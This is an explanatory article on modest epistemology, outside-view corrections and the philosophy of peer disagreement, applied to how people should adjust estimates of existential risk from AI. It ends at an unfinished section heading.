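# Modest epistemology and outside-view adjustment of existential risk estimates

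## Inside views, outside views and estimates of existential risk

Modest epistemology is the view that people should give their own reasoning no more weight than that of equally reliable people, and less than that of experts. It applies to disagreement in general, but it matters a good deal for estimating whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will lead to a disaster from which humanity never recovers. Suppose a reader finds no flaw in an argument that the risk is high and concludes that disaster is about as likely as not, then learns that other informed people who know the same argument put the risk anywhere from near zero to near certainty. The reader may struggle to tell whether those people have missed the force of the argument or the reader has missed a flaw in it, because the two situations can feel much the same.

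An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Because the term covers more than extinction, a person's estimate for existential catastrophe should be at least as high as their estimate for extinction alone. These estimates are credences, or degrees of belief stated as probabilities. A person with a credence of 50% in a claim finds it as likely to be true as false.

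We can normally check someone's credences by comparing them with outcomes. If a meteorologist announces a 30% chance of rain on a hundred different days, it should rain on about thirty of them. We can't check estimates of existential risk this way, because no existential catastrophe has ever happened. Human extinction would also leave nobody to record it, so any record people can consult will contain zero extinctions, however large the past risk was. Waiting for the outcome doesn't help much either. If humanity comes through the arrival of advanced AI unharmed, that result is less than twice as probable on a 5% estimate of catastrophe as on a 50% estimate (0.95 against 0.50), so it is weak evidence about which estimate was right.

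This lack of feedback probably makes the estimates worse as well as harder to check. When people give a range that they are 98% sure contains some unknown quantity, the true value should fall outside the range 2% of the time. *Intuitive Prediction*, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1977), summarised studies in which it typically fell outside more than 25% of the time. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature were an exception, and Kahneman and Tversky attributed their accuracy to the repetitiveness of the task and the feedback after each forecast. People who estimate AI risk have neither the repetition nor the feedback.

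### Where the inside and outside view come from

The idea of correcting an estimate with evidence from outside the case comes from the same 1977 report, which Kahneman and Tversky wrote for a research programme of the US Department of Defense. They separated two kinds of information. Singular information describes the case at hand, such as the author, style and plot of a new novel. Distributional information describes how similar cases turned out, such as how well novels sell in general. They claimed that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable, and neglect distributional information even when they have it.

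A building goes up on schedule only if the materials arrive, the workers don't strike, the weather holds, and so on. Each setback is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. With ten independent hazards of 5% each, it is about 40%. People who think through a plan step by step don't notice how these risks add up, and even if they add some slack, the new estimate usually stays too close to the old one. Kahneman and Tversky called this step-by-step thinking the internal approach. They recommended an external approach, in which the forecaster asks how long such projects usually take instead of trying to imagine how the plan might fail.

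An inside view is an estimate reached by reasoning about the details and causes of the case at hand. An outside view, in the original sense, is an estimate based on how often similar past cases had a given outcome. The cases treated as similar are the reference class, and the frequency of the outcome among them is the base rate.

The standard example is a team that Kahneman assembled in Israel in the 1970s to write a school curriculum on judgment and decision making. As he tells it in *Beware the 'inside view'*, after about a year he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than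 seven years or more than ten. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Until then, Fox had not connected what he knew about other teams with his own forecast, which was among the optimistic ones. The team carried on, and the book took another eight years.

Kahneman calls the close match a fluke and warns against treating it as evidence. One project can't validate a method, and Fox was recalling cases from memory. The case for the outside view rests on the more general idea that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and that a detailed plan can be very far off without anyone noticing.

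It's worth being clear that the outside view was never supposed to replace thinking about the details. The 1977 procedure combines the two:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here r measures how well forecasts of this type track outcomes, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies where similar books average 4,000. He thinks he could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, which Kahneman and Tversky convert into an r of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. If r were 0, the editor should forecast the average for every book, whatever he thought of it.

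Kahneman and Tversky suggested this to improve practice and said that nobody had yet evaluated it systematically. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) applied the idea to decisions in organisations, arguing that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and so anchor their forecasts on plans and scenarios. Planners eventually turned it into a routine method called reference class forecasting. The American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005, and *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes its first use on a real project, a tram line in Edinburgh.

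It is uncertain how much of this carries over to AI risk. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some problems are "essentially unique", such as predicting the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 or the date of a cure for leukaemia. They thought that experts on such problems have little or no relevant distributional information and must rely on singular information. They added that rephrasing a problem can sometimes help. Two inventions may be impossible to compare on cost but easy to compare on the percentage by which they overran their budgets. Whether anything similar works for AI depends on the choice of reference class, which is contested. In the curriculum story the outside view made a disappointing outcome look much more likely, whereas people who invoke it about AI mostly want to make catastrophe look less likely. The psychological finding is that people neglect base rates, and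 correcting for this can raise or lower an estimate.

### Kokotajlo's complaint

The term "outside view" spread from psychology to the online communities where much of the early debate about AI risk took place. In *Planning Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on that risk, recommended the outside view as a good remedy for over-optimistic plans. He limited this advice to personal projects and some small organisational ones, and excluded failures on the scale of Denver's airport.

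Later users were less careful. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, argued that the term had come to cover so many different operations that people should stop using it. Besides reference class forecasting, he had heard people apply it to:

- extrapolating a trend
- averaging the results of several methods
- adjusting for a suspected bias
- deferring to a large group, such as experts in a survey or the market
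- distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction
- starting from a low prior probability, even one that came from raw intuition

His list for "inside view" was about as mixed. It included detailed causal models, subject expertise, vivid imagining and deference to a trusted few, although deferring to many people counted as an outside view. One well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive appeared on both lists.

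Kokotajlo compiled the lists from what he called fuzzy memory of hundreds of conversations, and his guess that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class is also an impression, so both are weak evidence of how common the problem was. His argument doesn't depend on the problem being very common, though. If someone says that catastrophe is unlikely "on the outside view", the listener can't tell whether the claim is based on a dataset or only on a feeling that the whole subject is strange. Other methods called "outside view" also gain credibility from the good reputation of reference class forecasting. Bias correction is his clearest example. Looking up how late similar projects finished does correct a bias, but lengthening a forecast by some intuitive amount because "people here are biased towards short ones" is a different procedure, since the size of the change is based on intuition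 and nobody has looked for biases in the other direction.

He thought each method had its place, including suspicion of weird claims, but he wanted people to name the one they were using.

One later reviewer of the post agreed that people had overstated the strength of some arguments by calling them outside views, but kept using both terms. This reviewer thought that the things on the first list mostly look at patterns and the general shape of events, while those on the second look at mechanisms and specific pictures of how things work. A reader who knows which kind of argument is being made has a better idea of what it could establish. Using the terms this way doesn't imply that either kind is better, or that science backs the outside one. Another reviewer found the proposal too absolute, because people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and the usual remedy is to ask what they mean. Kokotajlo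 called this more moderate version sensible but stood by his own. He thought the disagreement was largely about how such a ban works in real conversations, and reports on that conflicted.

The distinction between patterns and mechanisms seems useful for describing arguments, but it is much less useful for deciding how far to adjust a risk estimate. "Many experts disagree" and "most technologies turned out fine" are both observations about patterns, but they support different adjustments and fail for different reasons.

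### Three corrections to one estimate

Three adjustments, here called outside-view corrections, cover most of what matters on Kokotajlo's list for someone with a worrying estimate of AI risk.

Deference means moving one's credence towards other people's because of who they are, not because of their arguments. It includes deferring to the many and to the few, which Kokotajlo found on opposite lists. A base-rate correction moves the estimate towards the frequency of the outcome in a reference class. An error discount adjusts for the chance that the argument behind the estimate is unsound. Kokotajlo doesn't list error discounts separately, but they resemble two items he does list, bias correction and the suspicion of weird claims, and are more disciplined than either. The question "How sure are we about all this AI stuff?" becomes an error discount once the speaker says how likely the argument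 is to be wrong and what they would believe if it were. Of his remaining items, averaging several methods is a way of combining estimates, and a low prior needs a source, such as a reference class, before it can correct an estimate.

Here is how each might act on the reader's 50%, with figures invented for illustration:

- **Deference:** the reader meets an equally reliable person who says 10%, gives both views equal weight, and moves to 30%.
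- **Base rate:** the reader thinks that 2% of comparable developments ended in catastrophe, trusts the detailed argument enough to keep half the distance from that figure, and moves to 26%.
- **Error discount:** the reader gives the argument an 80% chance of being sound, would believe 5% if it weren't, and moves to 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 5% = 41%.

All three lower the estimate here only because of the figures chosen. By the same averaging, someone who starts at 1% and meets an equally reliable person whose estimate is 21% should go up to 11%.

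It helps to keep deference separate from base-rate correction, even though deference can partly be understood as a base-rate correction with "claims that most experts reject" as the reference class. Kahneman's curriculum team shows why. Everybody on the team, including Fox, the one real expert, guessed that the work would take about two years. Deferring to colleagues, or to Fox alone, would not have corrected the mistake, which came to light only through the record of other teams. A success for base rates therefore does not automatically support deference. Each correction needs its own evidence, whether about how reliable the other people are, how often similar cases ended badly, or how often arguments of this kind turn out to be wrong.

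### Independent impressions and all-things-considered views

Deference also makes estimates harder to interpret. If the reader above now tells a friend "30%", the friend can't tell whether that number reflects only the reader's own assessment of the argument or also takes other people's opinions into account. The reader's independent impression, which is what they would believe if they gave no weight to others' opinions, is still 50%. Their all-things-considered view, which does take those opinions into account, is 30%.

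According to the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Independent impression*, the idea goes back to a comment that Rolf Nelson left on the blog Overcoming Bias in April 2008. Nelson regretted that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before they had factored in everyone else's. In *Naming beliefs*, posted on the same blog, the cryptographer Hal Finney (2008) asked readers for a name. He thought such beliefs were arguably more helpful to know, both for people who adopt the majority view as a policy and for everyone else. Suggestions included Yudkowsky's "independent impression" and the economist Robin Hanson's "independent belief", but no clear favourite emerged. Several writers later made the same distinction in other terms. Gregory Lewis, in his 2017 defence of epistemic modesty, contrasted credence "by my lights" with credence "all things considered".

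In *Independent impressions*, Michael Aird (2021) gives an example from existential risk. His own impression was that an unrecoverable dystopia might plausibly be more likely than extinction. Few people who had thought hard about such risks seemed to agree, so he moved his belief some way towards theirs and let the adjusted belief guide his research and career. He still sometimes reported his original impression, because a community whose members report only adjusted beliefs may become too certain and too uniform, and may count one person's reasoning several times.

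The two kinds of view differ only in whether they include deference to other people's opinions. A person with no access to anyone else's opinion could still consult a base rate or allow for mistakes in their own argument, so an independent impression may already include both of these corrections. Kokotajlo uses a separate phrase, "it seems to me that", for a view that the speaker has corrected neither for other people's opinions nor for their own biases.

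The line between impressions and beliefs isn't perfectly sharp. In 2009, Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk proposed that people separate impressions based on evidence they had verified themselves from beliefs that also draw on others' impressions. According to the EA Forum, Hanson praised the idea but pointed out that information can be indirect to varying degrees. He asked whether something he had recently looked up in an encyclopedia counted as his impression or his belief. Nearly everything anyone knows about AI comes from other people in this way. Being persuaded by someone's argument is not deference in the sense used here, but taking their experimental results on trust comes close, and an impression of AI risk that relied on no trust at all would rest on very little evidence.

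## The argument for deferring when experts disagree

A person who has worked through an argument about AI risk and found no flaw already has a reason to accept its conclusion. Learning that someone else rejects the conclusion gives them no new fact about AI, so it isn't obvious why their all-things-considered view should differ from their independent impression at all. The usual argument that it should has three premises:

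- The other person is an epistemic peer, meaning someone as likely as you to be right on this question, judged before the disagreement came to light.
- The disagreement alone gives you no reason to think that the other person is the one who made a mistake, unless you rely on the reasoning that the two of you dispute.
- If you have no independent reason of that kind, you should consider the two of you equally likely to be right, and the other person should do the same.

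If all three are true, each person should move towards the other.

### Two diners and one bill

The philosopher David Christensen (2007) gives a standard illustration in *Epistemology of Disagreement*. Five friends finish a restaurant meal, agree on a 20% tip and split the total evenly. Two of them work out the shares in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. They have done this many times and usually agreed, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Neither is unusually tired or has had more wine than the other, and neither feels more or less sure than usual. Christensen thinks it clear that the diner who got $43 should become less confident in that answer and more confident in $45. He also thinks the diner should give the two answers roughly equal credence, though he admits this is less obvious.

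The diner sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes without noticing. A different answer from a reliable friend is evidence that this may be one of those times, even though it adds nothing to what the diner knows about the bill.

In Christensen's other example, two meteorologists with equally good records study the same data and apply the same models, which require some judgement about which past weather patterns are similar. One arrives at a 55% chance of rain and the other at 45%. Christensen thinks they should adjust their estimates here too, although the data don't settle the answer as the bill does. Estimates of AI risk resemble the forecast more than the bill, except that nobody has a track record on existential catastrophes. Anyone who claims that two people are peers on this question has to rely on indirect signs, such as how much each knows and how carefully each reasons, so the argument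 for deference depends on how reliable those signs are.

### The independence principle

The diner could resist the second premise by reasoning that since the share is $43, the friend must have made a mistake, and the friend's answer is therefore no reason for doubt. The philosopher Richard Foley, whom Christensen quotes, defends a view close to this. He holds that when another person's opinion conflicts with mine, the conflict can itself defeat that person's credibility, because from my perspective they have become unreliable.

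Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, rules this out with a principle he calls Independence. When I assess the credentials of another person's belief about a claim, to decide whether and how to change my own, I must not rely on the reasoning behind my original view of it. The diner may still cite the friend's third glass of wine or poor record with long sums. The principle only excludes the circular argument from "I'm right" to "so they're wrong" to "so I can ignore them", which would let an amateur dismiss any number of experts.

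*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) argues that using your own verdicts to show that you are the better judge is circular and leads to absurdity. Two friends watch a long series of horse races, and each initially considers the other an equally good judge. Suppose that one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right every time they disagreed. After a hundred disagreements, that friend would expect to have been right in about seventy, and would be extremely confident of being the better judge, even though nobody had checked the result of a single race. Elga thinks that comparing verdicts in this way can't provide evidence of superiority, even if the friend really is the better judge.

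### The equal weight view

Elga concludes that when you learn that an adviser disagrees with you, your confidence in your own answer should match your "prior conditional probability that you would be right". This is the equal weight view. "Prior" means setting aside your own reasoning about the disputed issue and what you know of the adviser's. The probability needn't be one you held at an earlier time, since you may have thought the issue through years before you met the adviser. "Conditional" means taking into account what you have learned about the circumstances of the disagreement.

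Suppose you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, and you expect in advance that your friend will be the mistaken one in 80% of your hot-day disagreements. If you then disagree on a hot day, you should be 80% confident that you are right. The same rule applies to advisers who are better or worse than you, so it gives your two opinions equal weight only when you are peers.

The circumstances of a disagreement can include how absurd the other answer looks. If you calculate that your share of a modest dinner is $28 and your friend says $280, you may favour your own answer, because you would have expected beforehand to be right when your friend's answer seemed insane. But if your friend finds $28 equally insane, and each of you has been right in half of past disputes like this, your chance of being right is again 50%. Disputes about AI are probably closer to this second case,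 because people with very high and very low risk estimates often find each other's numbers absurd.

Despite its name, the view doesn't always require people to split the difference. In Christensen's example, someone reaches a credence of 92%, after lowering it slightly to allow for mistakes, and then learns that a peer independently reached 91%. The peer's answer makes a mistake less likely, so the first person should probably go above 92%, whereas simple averaging would lower their credence. Other ways of combining probabilities treat such cases differently, and a later section compares them.

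Elga also addresses the worry that the equal weight view would leave people with no opinions on anything controversial. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. When Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she still thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions. So she doesn't consider Beth a peer about abortion, and the equal weight view doesn't require her to give Beth's opinion the same weight as her own.

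This makes the view much less demanding than it first appears, and perhaps not demanding enough. People who disagree about AI catastrophe usually also disagree about how fast AI will improve and how hard it will be to control, so each could decline to treat the other as a peer for Ann's reason. But if the same mistaken assumption underlies all of a person's opinions on these questions, setting aside only one of those opinions leaves the mistake in place. Someone in Ann's position would do better to look for evidence of reliability that both sides accept.

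Elga accepts that a person with 99 genuine peers who have each assessed a question independently should give their own assessment about a hundredth of the total weight. Condorcet's jury theorem supports him. Daoust, in *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, applies it to a jury of 99 people who choose between two verdicts. If each juror has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is more likely to be right than any single juror. With a 60% chance each, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

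Daoust points out that the jury does so well only because its members keep applying their own different standards. A juror can trust the majority more than herself and still help the jury most by voting on her own judgement. The theorem also depends heavily on jurors forming their views independently. If the 99 people formed theirs by reading the same three essays, they may provide little more evidence than three people would.

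### Aumann's theorem and its conditions

Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) is often cited for the stronger claim that rational people can't knowingly disagree at all. It proves that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A prior is a person's credence before getting their own evidence, and a posterior is their credence afterwards. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

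An invented example shows how two people can reach agreement by sharing their estimates. A box holds either two red balls and one blue, or two blue and one red, and both people start out thinking it 50% likely that the box is mostly red. Each draws a ball in private and puts it back. If one draws red and the other blue, the first moves to 67% and the second to 33%. When they announce these numbers, each can work out which ball the other drew, and both return to 50%. If both draw red, both announce 67% and then move to 80%. They agree in either case, but the estimate they agree on isn't always between the ones they announced.

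In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson explain that a person's opinion gives "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". They argue that results similar to Aumann's hold under weaker assumptions, including some that allow for errors in reasoning, as long as people honestly seek the truth and have common priors. They conclude that many ordinary disagreements are not honest in this sense. People seem to start by assuming that they reason better than others, yet criticise others for assuming the same thing.

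Real people fail to meet these conditions in several ways:

- **Common priors.** Two people who disagree about AI may have started with different hunches about how dangerous new technologies are. Neither can recover what they would have believed before they had any evidence.
- **Bayesian updating.** Aumann's people revise their credences exactly as the probability calculus requires, and each knows that the other does. Nobody manages this with a long argument about a technology that doesn't exist yet.
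- **Common knowledge.** People often know each other's estimates only from surveys or hearsay, and may not know whether a number already includes deference.
- **Honest truth-seeking.** Some people have a job, a reputation or a political cause that depends on their stated view.

The theorem therefore can't establish that two people with different estimates of AI risk are being irrational. It also doesn't address the diners' problem, because Aumann's people have different information and never make mistakes in reasoning, whereas the diners have the same information and one of them has made a mistake. The theorem is still useful for diagnosing disagreements. If a disagreement persists after both sides know each other's opinions, at least one of the theorem's conditions has failed, and the two sides can try to find out which. A person who concludes that the other side reasons badly needs some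 independent evidence for that, which brings back the question that Elga and Christensen address.

### Lewis's strong modesty

Gregory Lewis turned the general idea into a procedure in his 2017 essay, which he wrote for the effective altruism community. A later summary, *In defence of epistemic modesty [distillation]*, gives the steps of what he calls strong epistemic modesty:

1. Rate the reliability of each person who has a view on the question. Lewis calls this their epistemic virtue, and it includes their knowledge, their intelligence and how much they care about the truth.
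2. Find out each person's independent impression.
3. Take the average of these impressions, weighted by reliability. Include your own, with no more weight than you would give to anyone else equally reliable.

Suppose that two people are equally good at identifying trees. One is 30% sure that a tree is an oak, and the other is 60% sure. A bystander with no other information should take the average, 45%. Lewis argues that each of the two should also adopt 45% as their all-things-considered view, because they want to be accurate as much as the bystander does, and a guess is no more likely to be right because it is their own. If a botanist whose guess deserves three times the weight of either of theirs then says 90%, the weighted average rises to (30 + 60 + 3 × 90) / 5 = 72%.

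The second step matters because people who have already deferred can distort the average. If a third, equally reliable person has an impression of 30%, the average of the three amateur impressions is 40%. But if the person whose impression was 60% has already moved to 45% and reports only that, the average is 35%, because the first person's 30% now counts one and a half times.

In practice, Lewis's advice is to adopt the experts' consensus if there is one and to be uncertain if there isn't. Many people accept this in general but think they have found an exception, often because they have an argument that seems to settle the matter. Lewis replies that they are probably mistaken, since people often believe this about arguments that experts know well and reject. If the argument doesn't appear in the literature, that may be because it is too weak. Someone who still thinks it is new and decisive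 should expect it to persuade an expert, and the best way to test this is to ask one.

Special knowledge doesn't exempt a person from deferring either. Someone who becomes well informed is the peer of other well-informed people, and an expert is only one among many. Lewis asks those who consider the experts biased whether they are any less biased themselves, and whether the experts' experience might still make the experts more reliable overall. Even if one group of experts deserves no trust, another group may be more reliable than the critic.

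These replies are a reasonable warning that people often overrate their own arguments, but the summary gives no figure for how often. Lewis allows that some people may recognise correct contrarian views more often than chance, though he doubts that anyone picks them correctly more than half the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes this kind of modesty and thinks that people can sometimes tell when experts are likely to be wrong. Lewis also concedes that modest people would have been slow to accept some correct moral views, such as the case for abolishing slavery, but he thinks this slowness would protect them from a larger number of mistaken enthusiasms.

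The procedure's main weakness is in the first step. Lewis's example is the existence of God. Most people believe in God, most philosophers don't, and most philosophers of religion do. He settles on about 10% after considering which groups are relevant, how each group selects its members and how independently they think. Someone else could follow the same three steps with different weights and reach a very different number. Strong modesty limits the weight a person gives to their own view, but they must still judge how reliable other people are.

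### Does the original evidence still count?

Thomas Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, argues that giving peers' opinions equal weight makes people ignore what their shared evidence supports. Suppose two peers study the same evidence, which supports a credence of 20% in some claim. One judges it correctly and says 20%, while the other badly overrates it and says 80%. If they split the difference, both end up at 50%.

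Kelly agrees that the one who said 80% should come down, but he denies that both must move equally far. After they meet, they have the original evidence and also know how each of them reacted to it. If the right answer is the midpoint, it is 50% whatever the original evidence supported. Their opinions would then have "swamped", in Kelly's word, the evidence those opinions were supposed to reflect.

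The problem is clearer when both people make a mistake. Suppose the evidence supports 30%, but one peer says 70% and the other 90%, and they settle on 80%. On Kelly's reading of the equal weight view, their shared confidence is now reasonable, even though their evidence still doesn't support it. He thinks rational belief can't be so easy to come by. This objection has some force for AI risk, because people who discuss it mainly with each other could talk themselves into high or low estimates in the same way.

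Under Kelly's alternative, the Total Evidence View, what people should believe after a disagreement depends on all their evidence, including both the original evidence and the opinions on each side. Kelly thinks even the person who judged the original evidence correctly should typically move somewhat toward a competent peer who disagrees. He also accepts that suspending judgement is correct in simple cases, such as a disagreement over which horse won a close race.

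Christensen replies that someone who defers correctly has responded well to one piece of evidence but hasn't made up for earlier mistakes. The person who said 80% had reason to be at 20% before the meeting and still has that reason afterwards, so their 50% isn't fully rational. The person who said 20% did everything right and then got misleading evidence, and a careful reasoner can reasonably change their estimate a lot in response.

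Kelly also asks of this reply how one person can be rational and the other not when both now have the same evidence and the same credence. Christensen answers that evidence about a person's own mistakes bears differently on that person's beliefs than on other people's. If a volunteer in a drug trial has a 50% chance of having taken a pill that impairs algebra without the user noticing, they should doubt their own solution to an algebra problem. An onlooker who solves the same problem and has the same information about the pill has no reason to doubt theirs. Similarly, a peer's dissent can check my reasoning in a way my own opinion can't. An impartial third peer who had weighed the evidence correctly, and then heard one person say 20% and the other 80%, should end up somewhere below 50%.

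Kelly seems right that agreement can't turn a bad argument into a good one. But his view is hard to apply, because someone who has misread the evidence usually feels just as sure as someone who has read it correctly. Neither can follow the advice "move less if you were right" without relying on the judgement in dispute. They can, however, go back over the evidence together, and someone who defers without doing so loses the chance to find the mistake.

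Kelly also questions whether a disagreement must mean somebody made a mistake. If a range of credences can be reasonable on the same evidence, two people at slightly different points in that range might both be entitled to keep their credences. In 2007 Christensen argued against this with a case of two doctors who weigh simplicity and fit with the data differently. One gives a 65% probability to a diagnosis that calls for an excruciating treatment, and the other gives it 35%. Christensen thought the first doctor couldn't order the treatment while granting that the colleague's figure had just as much support. He has since told 3:16 that he no longer thinks the case for deference is closely tied to whether evidence permits only one rational response.

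### Disagreement about deference itself

Philosophers who study disagreement disagree about how to respond to it. Someone who accepts the equal weight view and considers the philosophers who reject it peers should therefore become less confident in it. Critics take this to show that the view undermines itself.

In *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* (2010), Elga replies by restricting the view, so that people should move towards their peers on other topics but not on disagreement itself. He has a principled reason for this exception, drawn from an argument by the philosopher David Lewis, though it looks like special pleading. Daoust quotes Lewis's comparison with a consumer magazine that rates a rival magazine as a best buy and itself as unacceptable. Nobody could completely trust such a magazine. On this reasoning, any method for forming beliefs has to exempt itself, because a method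 that recommended a competitor would give incoherent advice.

Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing* (*Canadian Journal of Philosophy*), doesn't think the exemption works. People have reason to be modest about philosophy because philosophers so often go wrong, and theories of disagreement are philosophy too. Anyone certain of Elga's restricted view would have to explain how they found the truth about rationality when so many specialists missed it. Daoust's jury case also challenges Lewis's argument, since the jurors coherently keep using standards they consider less reliable than the group's.

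Christensen would let modesty apply to itself. He imagines a student, Modini, who is 95% confident of her answer to a well-known puzzle in decision theory. She learns that a little over 70% of decision theorists agree with her and more than 20% favour the other answer, so she lowers her confidence to 75%. Then she meets some senior students, whom she has good reason to consider better judges of rationality than she is. They insist that rational people trust their own minds and ignore evidence of their fallibility. She comes to think that they are probably right, but she stays at 75% on the puzzle. She now has a credence that she herself considers irrational. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, and many of them believe that it can never be rational.

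Kevin Dorst (2019), in *Modest epistemology*, gives a more general reason to doubt that. Dorst uses "modest" to describe someone who is unsure whether they are thinking rationally, rather than someone who defers to others. He argues that this uncertainty can itself be rational, and that it is needed to explain why a peer's disagreement has any force, since someone certain that they had assessed the evidence rationally would have much less to learn from it. He also argues that wherever such modesty is rational, epistemic akrasia can be too. He proposes a different guide, a principle he calls Trust, which makes precise the idea that what the evidence supports is likely to be true. If he is right, Modini's odd position is a general consequence of rational self-doubt and gives no special reason to reject deference.

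Christensen now rejects the defence that Modini would rather be accurate than rational. He had used this sort of defence before, but he thinks it fails as a general explanation because philosophers also disagree about how to measure the accuracy of a credence. One simple measure is the distance between the credence and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. By that measure, somebody who is 75% confident in a claim should expect an error of 0.375 from their own credence but only 0.275 from a credence of 95%. A modest person whose advisers favoured this measure would have to conclude that the less modest credence was more accurate.

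His new answer is simpler. Learning that a belief is irrational is usually a reason to revise it, because whatever made it irrational, such as tiredness, bias or lack of oxygen, usually also causes mistakes. The senior students' only complaint is that Modini failed to trust her own mind. That gives her no reason to think 75% is wrong, just as learning that a die is red gives a gambler no reason to change the odds.

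If this is right, people can rationally keep deferring while they doubt the theory that recommends it, and the self-undermining objection fails. Philosophers who hold that akrasia is always irrational will not accept this. Christensen's principle is also deliberately loose. It requires only that people's confidence "appropriately reflect" the evidence of their own fallibility, and he doesn't say how far anyone should move their estimate. Someone at 50% on AI catastrophe who meets a peer at 10% could accept his argument and still not know whether to settle on 30%.

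## When a person may trust their own reasoning over the experts

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) that people who try to be modest often talk themselves out of conclusions they had good reason to accept. The short book is about when someone can expect to do better than the institutions around them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson praises it in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky* and describes its subject as the question of when, if ever, it is rational to act as if you know better than the leading experts.

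Yudkowsky uses "modest epistemology" as a broad name for the view he rejects. It covers deferring to the majority, to academics or to other respected people. It also covers a reluctance to try anything unusual, on the grounds that you may be deluding yourself about your abilities. An argument against one of these attitudes may not work against the others.

### Rule M

The people who urged modesty on Yudkowsky had never stated it as a precise rule, so he wrote one and called it Rule M. To follow it, you work out the average reliability of the broad class of people who think they reason well, and assume that you are no more reliable than that. You ignore whatever sets you apart from the others in that class, because most of them also believe that something sets them apart.

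Suppose someone has studied probability, practised making forecasts and checked the results. Rule M puts this person in the same class as someone who trusts a holy book on every question, since both think their way of reasoning is good. Yudkowsky objects that probability theory requires people to use all their evidence. If people who practise and check their forecasts make fewer mistakes, someone who has done so should expect to make fewer too, even if cranks describe themselves in similar terms.

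The research on self-assessment doesn't support Rule M either. In the study by David Dunning and Justin Kruger that advocates of modesty often cite, test-takers in the bottom half thought they had beaten about 60% of the others, and those in the top half thought they had beaten about 70%. So people's opinions of their own ability are weak evidence of it. Rule M gives this evidence no weight, while Kahneman and Tversky's formula for correcting forecasts would give it a small one.

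Defenders of modesty often ask what Yudkowsky would say to a crank who used the same reasoning to dismiss the experts. He answers that no advice is safe from misuse, just as no programming language makes it difficult to write bad code. This is a fair answer if the aim is to restrain other people, but it doesn't help a sincere person who wonders whether they are the crank.

### The dreamer, the superintelligence and the atheist

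Yudkowsky attacks Rule M with cases where it leads to absurd conclusions. In one, everyone spends a third of their life dreaming and feels awake throughout. Only 67% of the moments when people feel awake are waking ones, so under Rule M you should be only 67% sure that you are awake now. Under the rule, you can't appeal to any difference between your present experience and a dream, because a dreamer might claim to notice the same difference.

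But waking life does differ from dreams. Suppose you are fifty times as likely to find the same words on a page when you look twice if you are awake than if you are dreaming (an invented figure). If the odds that you are awake start at 2 to 1, finding the same words raises them to 100 to 1, or about 99%. A dreamer may be too muddled to make this check properly, but that is no reason for a waking person to skip it.

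The example refutes Rule M, but it helps someone with an unusual estimate of AI risk less. People with very high or very low estimates can be well informed, articulate and confident. A dissenter needs to point to a feature that is more common among people who turn out to be right, and it's hard to find one as clear as the difference between waking and dreaming.

In Yudkowsky's next case, engineers build a machine far more intelligent than any human. Many psychiatric patients have believed that they were far more intelligent than other people, and all of them have been wrong so far. Under Rule M, the machine should conclude that it is also a psychiatric patient. Even if it remembers being built by engineers, the rule still applies, because patients also have unusual stories about where they came from.

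Under Rule M, no amount of evidence can change the conclusion here. The defenders of deference discussed earlier do allow evidence that one person is more reliable than another, as long as it doesn't depend on the reasoning in dispute. Christensen lets a diner cite a friend's third glass of wine, Elga takes account of how someone reasons in hot weather, and Lewis's procedure begins by rating each person's reliability. The machine could satisfy all of these writers by solving problems that no human can solve and letting humans check the answers. A person who claims unusual insight into AI catastrophe can't offer a demonstration like that.

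One reader of the book similarly argued that modest people in general would hardly be confident in a rule as sweeping as Rule M, and that in practice they recommend modesty to particular people on particular topics.

The case of the modest atheist is harder to answer. Someone had suggested to Yudkowsky that we should all think of our brains as randomly assigned boxes that produce opinions, so that nobody could assume their own box was better than average. Yudkowsky asked why this person didn't believe in God, given that most people do. The person replied, "Just no." Yudkowsky thought this answer showed that the person was using their own judgement to decide when to defer.

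If people could reject religion because no single religion has a majority, they could also reject modern physics, since no exact version of it has a majority either. Deferring only to leading scientists, who mostly don't believe in God, doesn't settle the matter either, because believers can reply that the real experts are their priests.

This refutes the idea that everyone's opinion should count equally. Hal Finney came fairly close to that idea. He treated the average opinion of humanity as his default on most issues, but allowed exceptions for good and convincing reasons. Lewis instead weights people by their reliability, which is how he reaches about 10% for the existence of God. Yudkowsky is still right that somebody has to choose the weights. A modest person can't delegate that choice entirely, because they would first have to decide whom to delegate it to.

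### Deferring to the reliable

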